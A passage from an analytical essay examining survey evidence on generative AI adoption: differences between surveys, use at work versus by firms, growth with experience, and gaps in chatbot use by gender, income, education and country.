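Gallup's 53 percent is higher than the RPS figure of 45 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and Pew found 38 percent of employed adults using chatbots for work in February 2026. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts as use. An accountant who used AI for three reports in a year would count as a user under Gallup's "a few times a year". In the RPS, the same accountant has to decide whether that is enough to count as using generative AI for the job. Pew asks about chatbots, so a programmer who uses AI only inside a code editor might answer no.

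Surveys differ on whether use at work is rising. According to the Stanford lab, surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show it rising towards half of workers, while one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a decrease. The lab points out that the surveys differ in sample size, in the populations they represent and in their questions about use. Those differences can easily account for different levels of use, but they don't by themselves explain why use fell in one survey and rose in the other two.

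A survey that recruits different people each time can show a fall in use simply because its latest group includes fewer enthusiasts. People might also stop thinking of a feature as generative AI once it becomes routine in their software, though this should lower the results of every survey. Gallup, which questioned 23,068 employees in August 2025, has seen its results move in the same direction as the RPS, so use is more likely rising than falling.

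### Workers and their employers

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms said they used AI, according to Allen, while 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Much of the gap arises because small firms count as much as large ones in the first figure.

Firms and workers may also have different standards for what counts as using AI. An employee who has a chatbot polish one email can truthfully report using it for work, but the owner, answering for the whole firm, may not think the email worth mentioning. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture only significant uses. Some respondents don't know whether their colleagues use AI, and about 10 or 11 percent of firms answered "do not know". Early workplace surveys also found employees using AI without telling their managers or IT departments.

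In Gallup's survey of employees for the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent used AI in their jobs and 47 percent said their organisation had integrated it, according to Kemp. One in five didn't know whether their organisation had.

The gap reverses when firms are weighted by how many people they employ. In a November 2025 survey of senior executives, firms employing 54 percent of the workforce used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. By comparison, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Allen doubts that secret use by employees still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives now report so much use. In large firms, employees who could use AI but don't may be more common than those who use it secretly. The executives are often light users too, with 35 percent spending up to an hour a week on AI and 29 percent between one and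 five hours.

Buying access to a chatbot also doesn't mean reorganising work around it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations, then asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. For more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who performed the task used AI for it. A majority did so for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and the share didn't exceed 70 percent for any task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. This looks more like individuals finding their own uses than employers redesigning jobs, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect at this stage.

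Privacy rules and the consequences of errors can also hold back use, even where AI seems suited to the work. Researchers who predicted AI use from the content of people's jobs expected 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants to use it, but only 16.8 percent did. By contrast, about half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, roughly double the predicted rate, perhaps because their jobs involve more planning and communication than their job title suggests.

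### Does use grow with experience?

If chatbots take time to learn, people should use them more as they gain experience. OpenAI reported that users' daily messages had risen 50 percent six months after they signed up, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that users merely dabble.

OpenAI sampled one in every thousand accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and followed them until the end of May. Only accounts opened by the end of November could have reached six months by then, so the six-month figure depends on about the first six weeks of sign-ups. For each person, OpenAI compared the messages sent in the latest 28 days with those sent in the first 28. It left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, presumably because they have no starting level to compare with.

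This exclusion makes the average user look more active, but the growth figure depends much more on how OpenAI handled data from people who quit ChatGPT after a few weeks. OpenAI does not explain how it did this.

Suppose ten people open accounts. Two never send a message, and the other eight each send 20 in the first month. Six months later, four of those eight have quit, and the other four each send 30 a month.

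| People included | Messages each, first month | Messages each, six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four who stayed | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| The eight who sent messages in the first month | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| All ten who signed up | 16 | 12 | −25% |

Leaving out the two people who never started raises the average from 16 messages to 20, but it still falls by 25 percent. Leaving out the four who quit turns that fall into a 50 percent rise. If OpenAI left out people who quit, its figure shows only that those who stay use ChatGPT more. If it counted them as sending zero messages, the result is far more impressive, because the remaining users must have sent enough extra messages to make up for everyone who left.

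The difference could be large. Sensor Tower estimates that apps such as ChatGPT and Claude keep only 16 percent of new American users after fourteen days. That estimate covers app downloads, while OpenAI's figure also includes people who use the website.

Bick and colleagues offer other evidence that people learn with experience. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work, and age, education and sex explained little of the difference. The economists think that learning to use AI for one purpose makes it easier to use for another. But people who started early were probably keener, and might have used AI for more tasks from their first week. Following the same workers over time would help show how much of the difference comes from learning.

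### Did people use early computers more?

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. This is hard to check because, as Bick and colleagues note, the Current Population Survey did not ask how intensively people used computers. The 1984 survey does compare how many days a week boys and girls used a home computer, but days are a poor substitute for hours, and we can infer little about office use from children's use at home.

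About 25 percent of workers used a computer for their jobs in 1984, but data on how long they used it are missing. AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours in spring 2026. To match that share, the 1984 users would have needed to spend an average of roughly a quarter of their work time on computers, or two hours of an eight-hour day. Many bank tellers, data-entry clerks and secretaries surely spent longer, while a manager might have checked a single report. The average could well have been above two hours. If so, computers took up a larger share of work hours three years after the IBM PC's launch than AI did three and a half years after ChatGPT's, although far fewer people used them.

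The 1984 figure includes mainframe terminals. Excluding them would reduce the PC's share of work hours, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

Chatbots probably get more use at home than computers did in 1984. About 5 percent of adults used a home computer that year, while 55 percent of working-age adults used generative AI outside work by spring 2026. If each of these AI users spent one hour a week on it, the home computer users of 1984 would have needed about eleven hours a week each to reach the same average per adult. Some hobbyists undoubtedly spent that long, but the average user seems unlikely to have done so, when so many were still learning to use the machine.

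## Why did early chatbot users skew male, and has the gap closed?

In ChatGPT's first few months, about 80 percent of its weekly users had typically masculine first names, according to Chatterji and colleagues, so men were about four times as likely as women to use it. Home computers also attracted more men at first, although women were more likely than men to use a computer at work in 1984, usually one their employer had chosen. ChatGPT's skew disappeared within three years, but men still use chatbots more often than women do, and in some countries they still make up most users.

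### Guessing gender from first names

ChatGPT's user records don't include gender, so Chatterji and colleagues inferred it from first names. They used several lists of masculine and feminine names, including the US government's records of popular baby names, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear*. In the data it now publishes, OpenAI counts a name only if more than 95 percent of people with that name are the same gender. It counts Maria as feminine and Robert as masculine, but excludes Jordan.

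Inferring gender from names misclassifies people whose name is more common among the other gender. Suppose 95 percent of people with a certain name are women. If men are four times as likely as women to use ChatGPT, as they were at the start, about 17 percent of the users with that name will be men. Far fewer women will have masculine names, so the true share of men in early 2023 was probably slightly above 80 percent. Once men and women use ChatGPT equally, the two errors roughly cancel out, so they are unlikely to have produced the later majority of feminine names.

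Ambiguous names are a bigger problem. OpenAI omits a country from its comparisons only if it can classify fewer than half of the active users' names. If it can't classify 49 percent of them, and 55 percent of the rest are feminine, women could be anywhere from 28 to 77 percent of users. The extremes are very unlikely, because everyone with an ambiguous name would have to be the same gender. But even a small imbalance matters when the measured share is close to half. If a fifth of users had ambiguous names and 40 percent of those users were women, a measured share of 52 percent would mean a true share of 49.6 percent.

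A better list of names would do little to improve these gender estimates. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2022) combined 36 sources from more than 150 countries and concluded that their method and competing ones were already close to the limit of what names can reveal about gender. The fall in the share of users with masculine names, from 80 percent to about half, is far too large to be a classification error, but the claim that women now outnumber men on ChatGPT is less certain.

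### The gap in other data

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation. An earlier version noted one exception, a survey of American technology workers in which women's use was 3 percent higher than men's, mainly because of senior women in technical jobs.

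eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports a pooled estimate that women had 22 percent lower odds of using AI than men. The usual summary of this work is that women were about 20 percent less likely to use AI, but the difference in likelihood depends on how many men use it. Odds are the share of people who use something divided by the share who don't. If half of men use AI, their odds are 1 and women's are 0.78, which means that 44 percent of women use it, a rate 12 percent below men's. If a tenth of men use AI, the same 22 percent gap in odds puts women's rate 20 percent below men's.

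Pooling the studies makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the average doesn't describe any real population. It depends on whom researchers happened to study, and the samples included Danish workers, postdoctoral scientists and Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some studies asked about any use and others about regular use. The studies also took place at different times, while the gap was changing.

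Otis and colleagues checked the surveys against web traffic. They estimated that women were 42 percent of visitors to ChatGPT's website between November 2022 and May 2024, and 31 percent of visitors to the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A World Bank study, also based on web traffic, put women at 33 percent of ChatGPT's users. The two ChatGPT estimates imply that men were between 1.4 and 2 times as likely as women to use it. Traffic firms also have to estimate visitors' gender, so these figures are no more certain than those inferred from names.

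Individual surveys from the same period also found a large gap. Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) surveyed 890 heads of American households in February 2024 for *The gen AI gender gap*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper. Half of the men and 37 percent of the women had used generative AI in the past year. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024 for *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* Among these students, 76 percent of the men and 61 percent of the women used generative AI at least occasionally.

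### How ChatGPT's users changed

The share of ChatGPT users with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share was still above half in the first quarter of 2026, and it remained above half in the company's June update.

The gap closed because more women than men joined, not because men left. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and about 700 million in July 2025. If the gender shares among users with classifiable names apply to all users, the number of men grew from about 63 million to 336 million and the number of women from 37 million to 364 million. Women were therefore about 55 percent of the 600 million users added. That small majority was enough to reverse the overall balance because new users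 outnumbered the early ones by about six to one.

Aaron Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, gave a similar explanation for the change. He described the early adopters as "mostly men in tech" in Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, and told Axios (*The ChatGPT gender gap is closing*, 2025) that reaching people beyond that group had been key. This is plausible, since ChatGPT came from a technology company, word of it spread first among people who follow the industry, and most programmers are men. But the name data don't include users' occupations, so they can't confirm this explanation.

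American surveys show a similar change. In 2024, Pew found that men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By February 2026, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used them, according to Gottfried and colleagues, who treated these shares as similar.

Part of that change could come from a new question. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. Bick and colleagues had found that a similar filter hid some users in their own survey. Women are less likely than men to have heard of chatbots, so Pew's filter may have hidden more women than men. But it probably doesn't explain the whole eight-point fall in the gap. To do so, it would have had to lower women's rate by at least eight points more than men's, and the filter in Bick and colleagues' survey lowered the overall rate by only 5 to 6 points.

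### Where men still lead

Gottfried and colleagues found that 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women used chatbots every day. Among chatbot users alone, 54 percent of men and 43 percent of women used them daily. If female users had matched the male rate, about 25 percent of all women would have been daily users. More than five points of the seven-point gap therefore arise because female users were less likely than male users to use chatbots daily, and less than two because a smaller share of women used chatbots at all.

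Men also use a wider range of products. Equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, but 22 percent of men use Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 13 percent of women. Men are also more likely to use Gemini, Grok and Claude. Since men and women are nearly equally likely to use chatbots overall, many of these men must also use ChatGPT.

The table compares several measures of use. The last column shows how far women's rate falls below men's, as a percentage of men's rate.

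| Survey and measure | Men | Women | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, early 2024: any use in a year | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, early 2024: weekly use | 19% | 12% | 37% |
| Carvajal and colleagues, 2023–24: at least occasional use | 75.7% | 60.7% | 20% |
| Carvajal and colleagues, 2023–24: paid subscription | 23.3% | 10.7% | 54% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, 2026: any use | 50% | 47% | 6% |
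| Gottfried and colleagues, 2026: daily use | 27% | 20% | 26% |

In all three surveys, the relative gap is larger for the measure that takes more commitment.

An update of the pooled study covers 76 sources and about 319,000 people. Overall, 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used generative AI, according to *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026). Men's rate was 22 percent higher than women's, which means women's was 18 percent lower than men's. These totals combine old and new surveys, so they overstate the current gap. The researchers found that it narrowed to around 16 percent by early 2025, then stopped shrinking. Women also spent less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools, based on web traffic, and the difference was growing for the most advanced products.

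This stall does not necessarily contradict the female majority in OpenAI's data, because the sources cover different products and populations. OpenAI counts only ChatGPT, which American men and women already use at equal rates. Its figures also exclude business accounts and its programming tool Codex, which men may well use more than women do. The pooled surveys cover more than 100 countries and many products, while Pew's figures describe only American adults.

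Another apparent conflict, which is harder to settle, is between men's lead in daily use and OpenAI's report that people with feminine names account for most "usage" worldwide. Some of OpenAI's published figures count users and others count messages, which gives heavy users more weight, so "usage" could mean either. Women may use the consumer version of ChatGPT as heavily as men do, in which case men's lead would have to come from work accounts and other chatbots, or from countries with a different pattern, such as the United States.

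The gender split also varies widely by country. OpenAI lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the places where messages from people with feminine names most exceed those from people with masculine names. Use skews most male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

Europe falls between these extremes. *From Exposure to Adoption* finds that men across 35 European countries were 4.1 percentage points more likely than women to use AI at work. In Germany, a study of more than 4,800 working-age people found that women used AI less often and less intensively than men, even in comparable circumstances, one of its authors told IAB-Forum, the magazine of a German employment research institute.

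### Knowledge, privacy and trust

Aldasoro and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of generative AI from 1 to 7. Men averaged 3.4 and women 2.7. The economists then used regressions to estimate how much of the gap in use remained between men and women who were otherwise alike.

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 points |
| Age, income, education, work and other characteristics | 10.4 points |
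| These characteristics, plus privacy and trust | 7.5 points |
| These characteristics, plus expected benefits and risks | 8.4 points |
| These characteristics, plus self-rated knowledge | 0.5 points |

The explanations overlap, because people who know more about AI may also trust it more. To separate them, Aldasoro and colleagues multiplied the difference between men and women on each factor by the change in use associated with that factor when the others stay constant. For example, if women scored half a point lower on knowledge, and each point went with 14 percentage points more use, knowledge would account for 7 percentage points of the gap. In the real data, accounting for all the factors together reduced the gap, and knowledge made up about 74 percent of that reduction. Privacy and trust made up about half of the rest, and expected benefits and risks made up the other half.

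This result is much weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because people learn about chatbots mainly by using them. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year will probably rate their knowledge higher as a result. Comparing men and women with equal knowledge is then close to comparing men and women who already use AI equally. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and use go together and that their findings aren't necessarily causal.

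Privacy concerns explain less of the gender gap than the paper's summary suggests. Men and women both averaged 5.7 out of 7 when asked how much sharing information with AI tools would increase the risk of data breaches. Their worries about data abuse were also almost identical, and they differed little in how much they trusted banks, government or technology companies to store their data safely. The clear differences were in how much they trusted AI compared with humans. On medical matters, for example, men averaged 3.1 out of 7 and women 2.5.

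Men thought AI slightly more likely to cost them their jobs or lower their pay than women did, so fear of losing work doesn't explain the gap either. Men also put the chance that AI would make them more productive at 26 percent on average, compared with 19 percent among women.

Worries about AI's wider effects on society may matter more. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which uses British survey data from 2023 and 2024, reports that men led women by 5.3 percentage points in frequent personal use. The gap was 16.8 points among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health. It was still 4.7 points among people who were optimistic about AI, so making women as optimistic as men would probably leave most of the gap. The gap was also unusually wide among people aged 18 to 24, where the figures were 36 percent for men and 22 percent for women.

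### Jobs and the need for training

One possible explanation for the gap is that men and women do different work, and a programmer has more use for a chatbot than a nursery worker does. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested this explanation in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. They invited 100,000 Danish workers to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024, and about 18,000 gave usable answers. All of them worked in one of 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The economists took the workers' occupations, pay and work histories from government records instead of relying on their own accounts.

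Within the same occupation, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was 14 points after adjusting for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and 12 points between people who also had the same employer and a similar mix of tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* similarly found that adjusting for occupation, industry and other characteristics reduced the gap in Europe only from 4.1 to 4.0 points. Men's lead was largest in the jobs best suited to generative AI.

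The Danish women and men thought ChatGPT was about equally useful. On average, women estimated that it could halve the time an ordinary worker needed for 37 percent of the tasks in their occupation, and men estimated 38 percent, though women were less sure of their estimates. The two groups differed more on tasks for which people expected large time savings but still didn't plan to use ChatGPT. Among these women, 45 percent said they needed training. Men more often cited employers' restrictions or confidential data.

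It seems strange that people would need training to use a tool that accepts ordinary language. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some were reluctant to try it, since people who had already used it were less likely to say they needed training. Still, 13 percent of those who had tried it and expected large savings said they needed training, and they may have been unsure whether an answer was good enough to send to a client.

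The economists also ran an experiment in which they told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. The workers revised their own estimates, women more than men, but neither men nor women used ChatGPT more in the next two weeks. This qualifies the BIS result, because telling people that AI is useful doesn't seem to be enough. If a lack of knowledge holds women back, it is more likely that they don't know how to use a chatbot.

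Employers can provide that kind of help. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined the first survey with another from 2024, covering 25,000 workers in total. By 2024, most employers encouraged chatbot use, and training was common. They found that these efforts raised adoption and narrowed the gaps between groups of workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in these occupations have introduced chatbot initiatives. The timing fits the closing of the gender gap well, but firms weren't assigned to encourage AI at random, and those that did may already have had keener staff.

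Digital skills alone may not close the gap. In the British data, higher digital literacy was associated with a larger increase in AI use among young men than among young women. Someone can be good with computers and still not know whether their manager will approve of an AI-written report, so general computer courses may help less than job-specific training.

### Rules against AI and fear of cheating

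Students have a different reason to hold back, because using AI may break the rules. Carvajal and colleagues asked the Norwegian students to imagine a course on environmental policy. They told a random half that the professor allowed ChatGPT and the rest that the professor banned it, then asked all the students how likely they were to use it.

| Professor's rule | Men who would probably use it | Women who would probably use it | Gap |
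|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 points |
| ChatGPT forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 points |

The small gap when ChatGPT was allowed was not statistically significant. The ban reduced men's intended use by about 21 percentage points and women's by 37. Because students were randomly assigned to see one rule or the other, the rule itself must have caused the difference in their answers. But the students were describing an imaginary course, and two-thirds of the men were willing to say they would break its rules. Either group might behave differently in a real course.

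Women were also more likely to see AI as cheating. Half of them disagreed that using ChatGPT for assignments was equivalent to cheating, compared with 64 percent of men. The school had no AI policy until December 2023, so cautious students could reasonably have assumed they shouldn't use AI.

Women with higher school grades were less likely to use AI regularly. Fewer than 55 percent did in the top three of five groups ranked by grades, compared with 88 percent in the bottom two. Men's use varied little with grades. Only 145 women reported their grades, or about 29 per group, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall relationship is strong. High-achieving women may have used AI less because they had more to lose if accused of cheating.

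Women at the school seem to have caught up quickly. Only 34 percent of women in a first-year course used AI at least occasionally, compared with 85 percent or more of women in later years. Among students surveyed before the school issued its policy, men were more likely than women to say they used AI "all the time", but this gap was absent among those surveyed afterwards. The second group was smaller and consisted of different students, so the policy may not have caused the change. Men in both groups were more likely to pay for a subscription.

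Persistence may help explain that remaining difference. When ChatGPT didn't give the answer they wanted, 71 percent of men and 55 percent of women kept trying. Carvajal and colleagues accounted for almost all of the 15-point gap in use by adjusting for persistence, enjoyment, views on cheating and many other attitudes. Their finding has the same weakness as the BIS result, since people who use a chatbot more have more chances to learn to enjoy it.

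Rules can't explain the whole early gap, because most people who try a chatbot at home aren't breaking any. In the Danish survey, men cited their employer's restrictions as the obstacle more often than women did. Rules may still have delayed many female students, and perhaps some office workers, until schools and employers made clear what they allowed.

### Offering men and women the same access

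Unequal access does not seem to fully explain why women used chatbots less than men. Otis and colleagues gave women and men in Kenya the same opportunity to use them. In one study, they gave 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and women were 14 percent less likely than men to ask it for advice. In another, they offered 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT, and women were 12 percent less likely to use it.

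These gaps are smaller than the pooled average of around 20 percent, but the difference doesn't show how much of the gap access explains, because the average comes from other countries and from surveys in which many people already had access. The Kenyan results do show that access wasn't the only obstacle. But everyone in the Kenyan studies already used WhatsApp or Facebook, so the results leave out women who don't have their own phone or aren't online.

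Women without a smartphone or internet access matter most to the gender gap in countries where ChatGPT's users are still mainly men. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, women are much less likely than men to own a smartphone or use the internet. A free chatbot costs a woman without a phone far more than it costs an American woman who already has one. OpenAI's data can't show how much of the gap in these countries comes from access, because they include only people who already use ChatGPT.

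Some women with good access to education have not heard of ChatGPT. In a survey of Sudanese medical students, *Shaping the future of medical education* found that 75.1 percent of men and 60.9 percent of women knew of it, while 55.3 percent of men and 35.0 percent of women used it. If women had been as likely as men to know of ChatGPT, and those who knew of it had still used it at the same rate, about 43 percent of women would have used it. Awareness would then explain about eight points of the 20-point gap in use. It can explain much less in the United States, where 84 percent of women and 89 percent of men had heard at least a little about chatbots by 2026.

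### Which explanations fit the timing?

Whatever closed the gap must have changed between 2022 and 2026. Women's greater doubts about AI don't fit, because they are still there. In February 2026, 33 percent of American women expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years, and 17 percent expected it to affect them well. Among men, 27 percent expected a bad effect and 29 percent a good one. Women now use chatbots at nearly the same rate as men despite these doubts, so distrust evidently doesn't stop most of them from starting.

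In the same survey, 40 percent of women and 34 percent of men had a smartwatch, so a general reluctance among women to buy or try new technology doesn't explain the gap any better.

A simple delay in women's adoption is more plausible, but it doesn't quite match the numbers. Suppose men and women both follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 80 percent, and women are far enough behind that men are four times as likely to use chatbots at the start. The gap would then grow to about 27 percentage points before closing, but American surveys in 2024 found gaps of 11 to 13 points. This is only a rough test, because the four-to-one ratio describes ChatGPT's users worldwide, but it suggests that the first users came from a small, unusually male group and that the wider public was never as divided by gender.

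That favours Chatterji's account, in which ChatGPT began among men in technology and then reached everyone else. Growing familiarity would have helped, since people could now hear about chatbots, or know someone who used one, without following technology news. Clearer rules and training from employers probably sped up the change among students and office workers, but they can't have been the main cause for ChatGPT as a whole, because by mid-2025 most messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work.

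Differences in confidence and perceived usefulness better match the remaining gap in daily use. Among American adults, 22 percent of men and 15 percent of women felt extremely or very confident using chatbots, and 35 percent of men and 25 percent of women said chatbots helped their productivity. Men were also somewhat more likely to use chatbots for work, news and fun, while women were slightly more likely to use them for emotional support. Cause and effect are again hard to separate, since people who use a chatbot every day will probably become more confident and find more uses for it.

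Programmers account for only a small part of men's lead. About 6.5 million Americans work in computing and mathematical jobs, and roughly three-quarters of them are men. These jobs employ nearly 4 percent of adult men and just over 1 percent of women. If 70 percent of people in these jobs used chatbots every day, compared with 20 percent of everyone else, the difference would account for a little over one point of the seven-point gap. Other jobs may account for more of it, but the Danish and European studies found large differences between men and women doing similar work.

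The gap in daily use might close later, as the gap in any use did. Frequent users are still a minority, and in 2026 women trailed men in daily use by the same proportion as they had in any use two years earlier. But the gap might also persist, as it did with the internet. By 2000, American women were nearly as likely as men to go online, but five years later male users still went online more often than female users.

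## Why do richer people use chatbots more when the basic product is free?

By February 2026, American men and women were almost equally likely to use chatbots, but richer Americans were more likely to use them than poorer ones. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49 percent of middle-income and 41 percent of lower-income adults. They counted a family of three as lower-income if it earned less than about $51,900 a year and as upper-income if it earned more than about $155,600, after adjusting for local living costs.

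The OECD reports a similar contrast across its member countries in 2025. The gap in generative AI use was about 21 percentage points by both income and education, but only 4.2 points between men and women.

The table shows how American income groups differed in the Pew survey.

| Share of US adults who | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 41% | 49% | 66% |
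| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 36% | 44% | 59% |
| Have heard nothing about chatbots | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Expect AI to affect them well | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to affect them badly | 32% | 32% | 24% |
| Have a smart speaker | 27% | 37% | 46% |
| Have a smartwatch | 31% | 39% | 47% |

The gap between richer and poorer Americans is about as wide for chatbot use as for ownership of gadgets that people have to buy. Upper-income adults were 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot, 1.7 times as likely to have a smart speaker and 1.5 times as likely to have a smartwatch. Since a chatbot costs almost nothing to try, most of the gap in chatbot use must come from something other than price, such as how much people expect to gain or whether they know enough about chatbots to try one.

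### Is the income gap growing?

Pew's 2026 report compares use by men and women with 2024 levels but doesn't do the same for income groups, so it can't show whether the gap in use between richer and poorer adults has widened.

There is some evidence from teenagers that poorer families are catching up, at least in awareness. Neowin's *US teens from richer families are more likely to have heard of ChatGPT* reports a 2024 Pew survey in which 67 percent of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 84 percent in households earning over $75,000. Awareness had risen 26 points in a year in the poorest group and about 10 points in the others, so the gap between the poorest and richest groups had shrunk from roughly 33 points to 17.

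Among teenagers, the income gap reverses for heavy use in schoolwork. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* finds that teenagers in households earning under $75,000 are more likely than richer teenagers to use chatbots for all or most of their schoolwork. This may be partly because richer families can more easily pay for a tutor.

Lower-income adults may be only a few years behind upper-income adults in using chatbots. About a third of U.S. adults had used ChatGPT in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, and 44 percent had a year later. Nobody has shown that chatbot use is rising as fast among lower-income adults, but if it also rises by ten points a year, it will reach the upper-income group's current level in about two and a half years. Home computers took far longer to reach lower-income households,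 since those earning $10,000 to $14,999 were less likely to have one in 1997 than the richest households had been in 1984.

### Education and desk jobs

Any increase in pay from using chatbots is unlikely to explain much of the income gap in chatbot use, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings when they linked their Danish surveys to payroll records.

A more plausible explanation is that richer people tend to have more education and different jobs. According to Pew, about 51 percent of Americans with a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT in early 2025, compared with 33 percent of those with some college and 18 percent of those with a high school education or less.

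Education can produce a gap in chatbot use between richer and poorer people even if income itself has no effect. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 35 percent of non-graduates use chatbots, whatever they earn. If graduates make up 70 percent of a richer group and 20 percent of a poorer one, then 52.5 percent of the richer group and 40 percent of the poorer group use them. This 12.5-point gap is half the one Pew found. The 25-point difference between graduates and non-graduates in this example is about the same as in the 2025 survey, so education could plausibly account for a large part of the actual gap between income groups.

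Desk jobs probably matter too, because a chatbot can help with more of an accountant's work than a warehouse worker's. If 70 percent of upper-income adults and 35 percent of lower-income adults had desk jobs, desk workers would have to be 71 percentage points more likely than everyone else to use chatbots for jobs alone to produce a 25-point gap. That is not credible when so many people use chatbots outside work. Many desk jobs also require a degree, so the effects of jobs and education overlap and can't simply be added together.

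The Pew and OECD figures on the income gap are not adjusted for education, occupation or age. Retired people, for example, often have lower incomes and rarely use chatbots. Two studies described earlier compare people with similar jobs, but neither measures the income gap in the whole population.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 Danish occupations suited to ChatGPT. Those who used it had earned only slightly more than non-users before it came out. This suggests that pay matters little among people whose work suits a chatbot. However, the survey left out most low-paid manual jobs, and Danish wages are unusually equal, so the link between pay and use could be stronger elsewhere.

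The second is OpenAI's study of its own users, by Chatterji and colleagues. The World Bank's blog post *AI Chatbots* summarises it as finding that educated people and those in highly paid professional and technical jobs were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work. In the study, work accounted for 37 percent of messages from users without a bachelor's degree and 46 percent from users with one. Adjusting for occupation, industry, age and other characteristics roughly halved this difference. Everyone in the data already used ChatGPT, so the result can't show why other people never start.

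Employers can also give their staff chatbots, and the OECD reports that 52.0 percent of large firms use AI, compared with 17.4 percent of small ones. But in 2025, 41.1 percent of employed people used generative AI, compared with 36.7 percent of unemployed people, who have no employer to provide it. Unemployed people are younger on average, which probably raises their rate, but the small difference still suggests that access through an employer is not the main reason people use chatbots. Students, few of whom earn much themselves, had the highest rate, at about three-quarters.

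### Awareness and expectations

Lower-income Americans are less likely to have heard of chatbots. Pew found that 79 percent had heard at least a little about them, compared with 96 percent of upper-income adults. Assuming everyone who used a chatbot had heard of one, about 52 percent of lower-income adults who knew of chatbots used them. At that rate, raising awareness to 96 percent would bring lower-income use to about 50 percent, closing nine points of the 25-point gap in use.

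This is probably an overestimate, because people who haven't heard of chatbots may be less interested in technology than those who have. Comparing people who have heard "a lot" would be even less convincing, since using chatbots is one of the main ways to hear a lot about them.

Upper-income adults were also twice as likely as lower-income adults to expect AI to affect them positively. Among lower-income adults, 27 percent were unsure, compared with 11 percent of upper-income adults. Less positive expectations could discourage people from trying a chatbot, but probably not very much. Women had almost the same expectations as lower-income adults and were only slightly more aware of chatbots, yet they trailed men in use by only three percentage points, while lower-income adults trailed upper-income adults by 25.

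The income gap in basic use has outlasted the gender gap, perhaps partly because people learn about chatbots from those they know. Men and women have similar levels of education, and many live together, so if one partner finds a use for ChatGPT, the other can learn about it. Lower-income people are more likely to have partners, friends and colleagues with lower incomes, who are less likely to be able to show them how to use a chatbot. However, the surveys don't ask how people learned about chatbots.

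### Are poorer countries catching up?

Chatbot use is also higher in richer countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South (broadly, the poorer ones). It describes the gap as widening. The table adds figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

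| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

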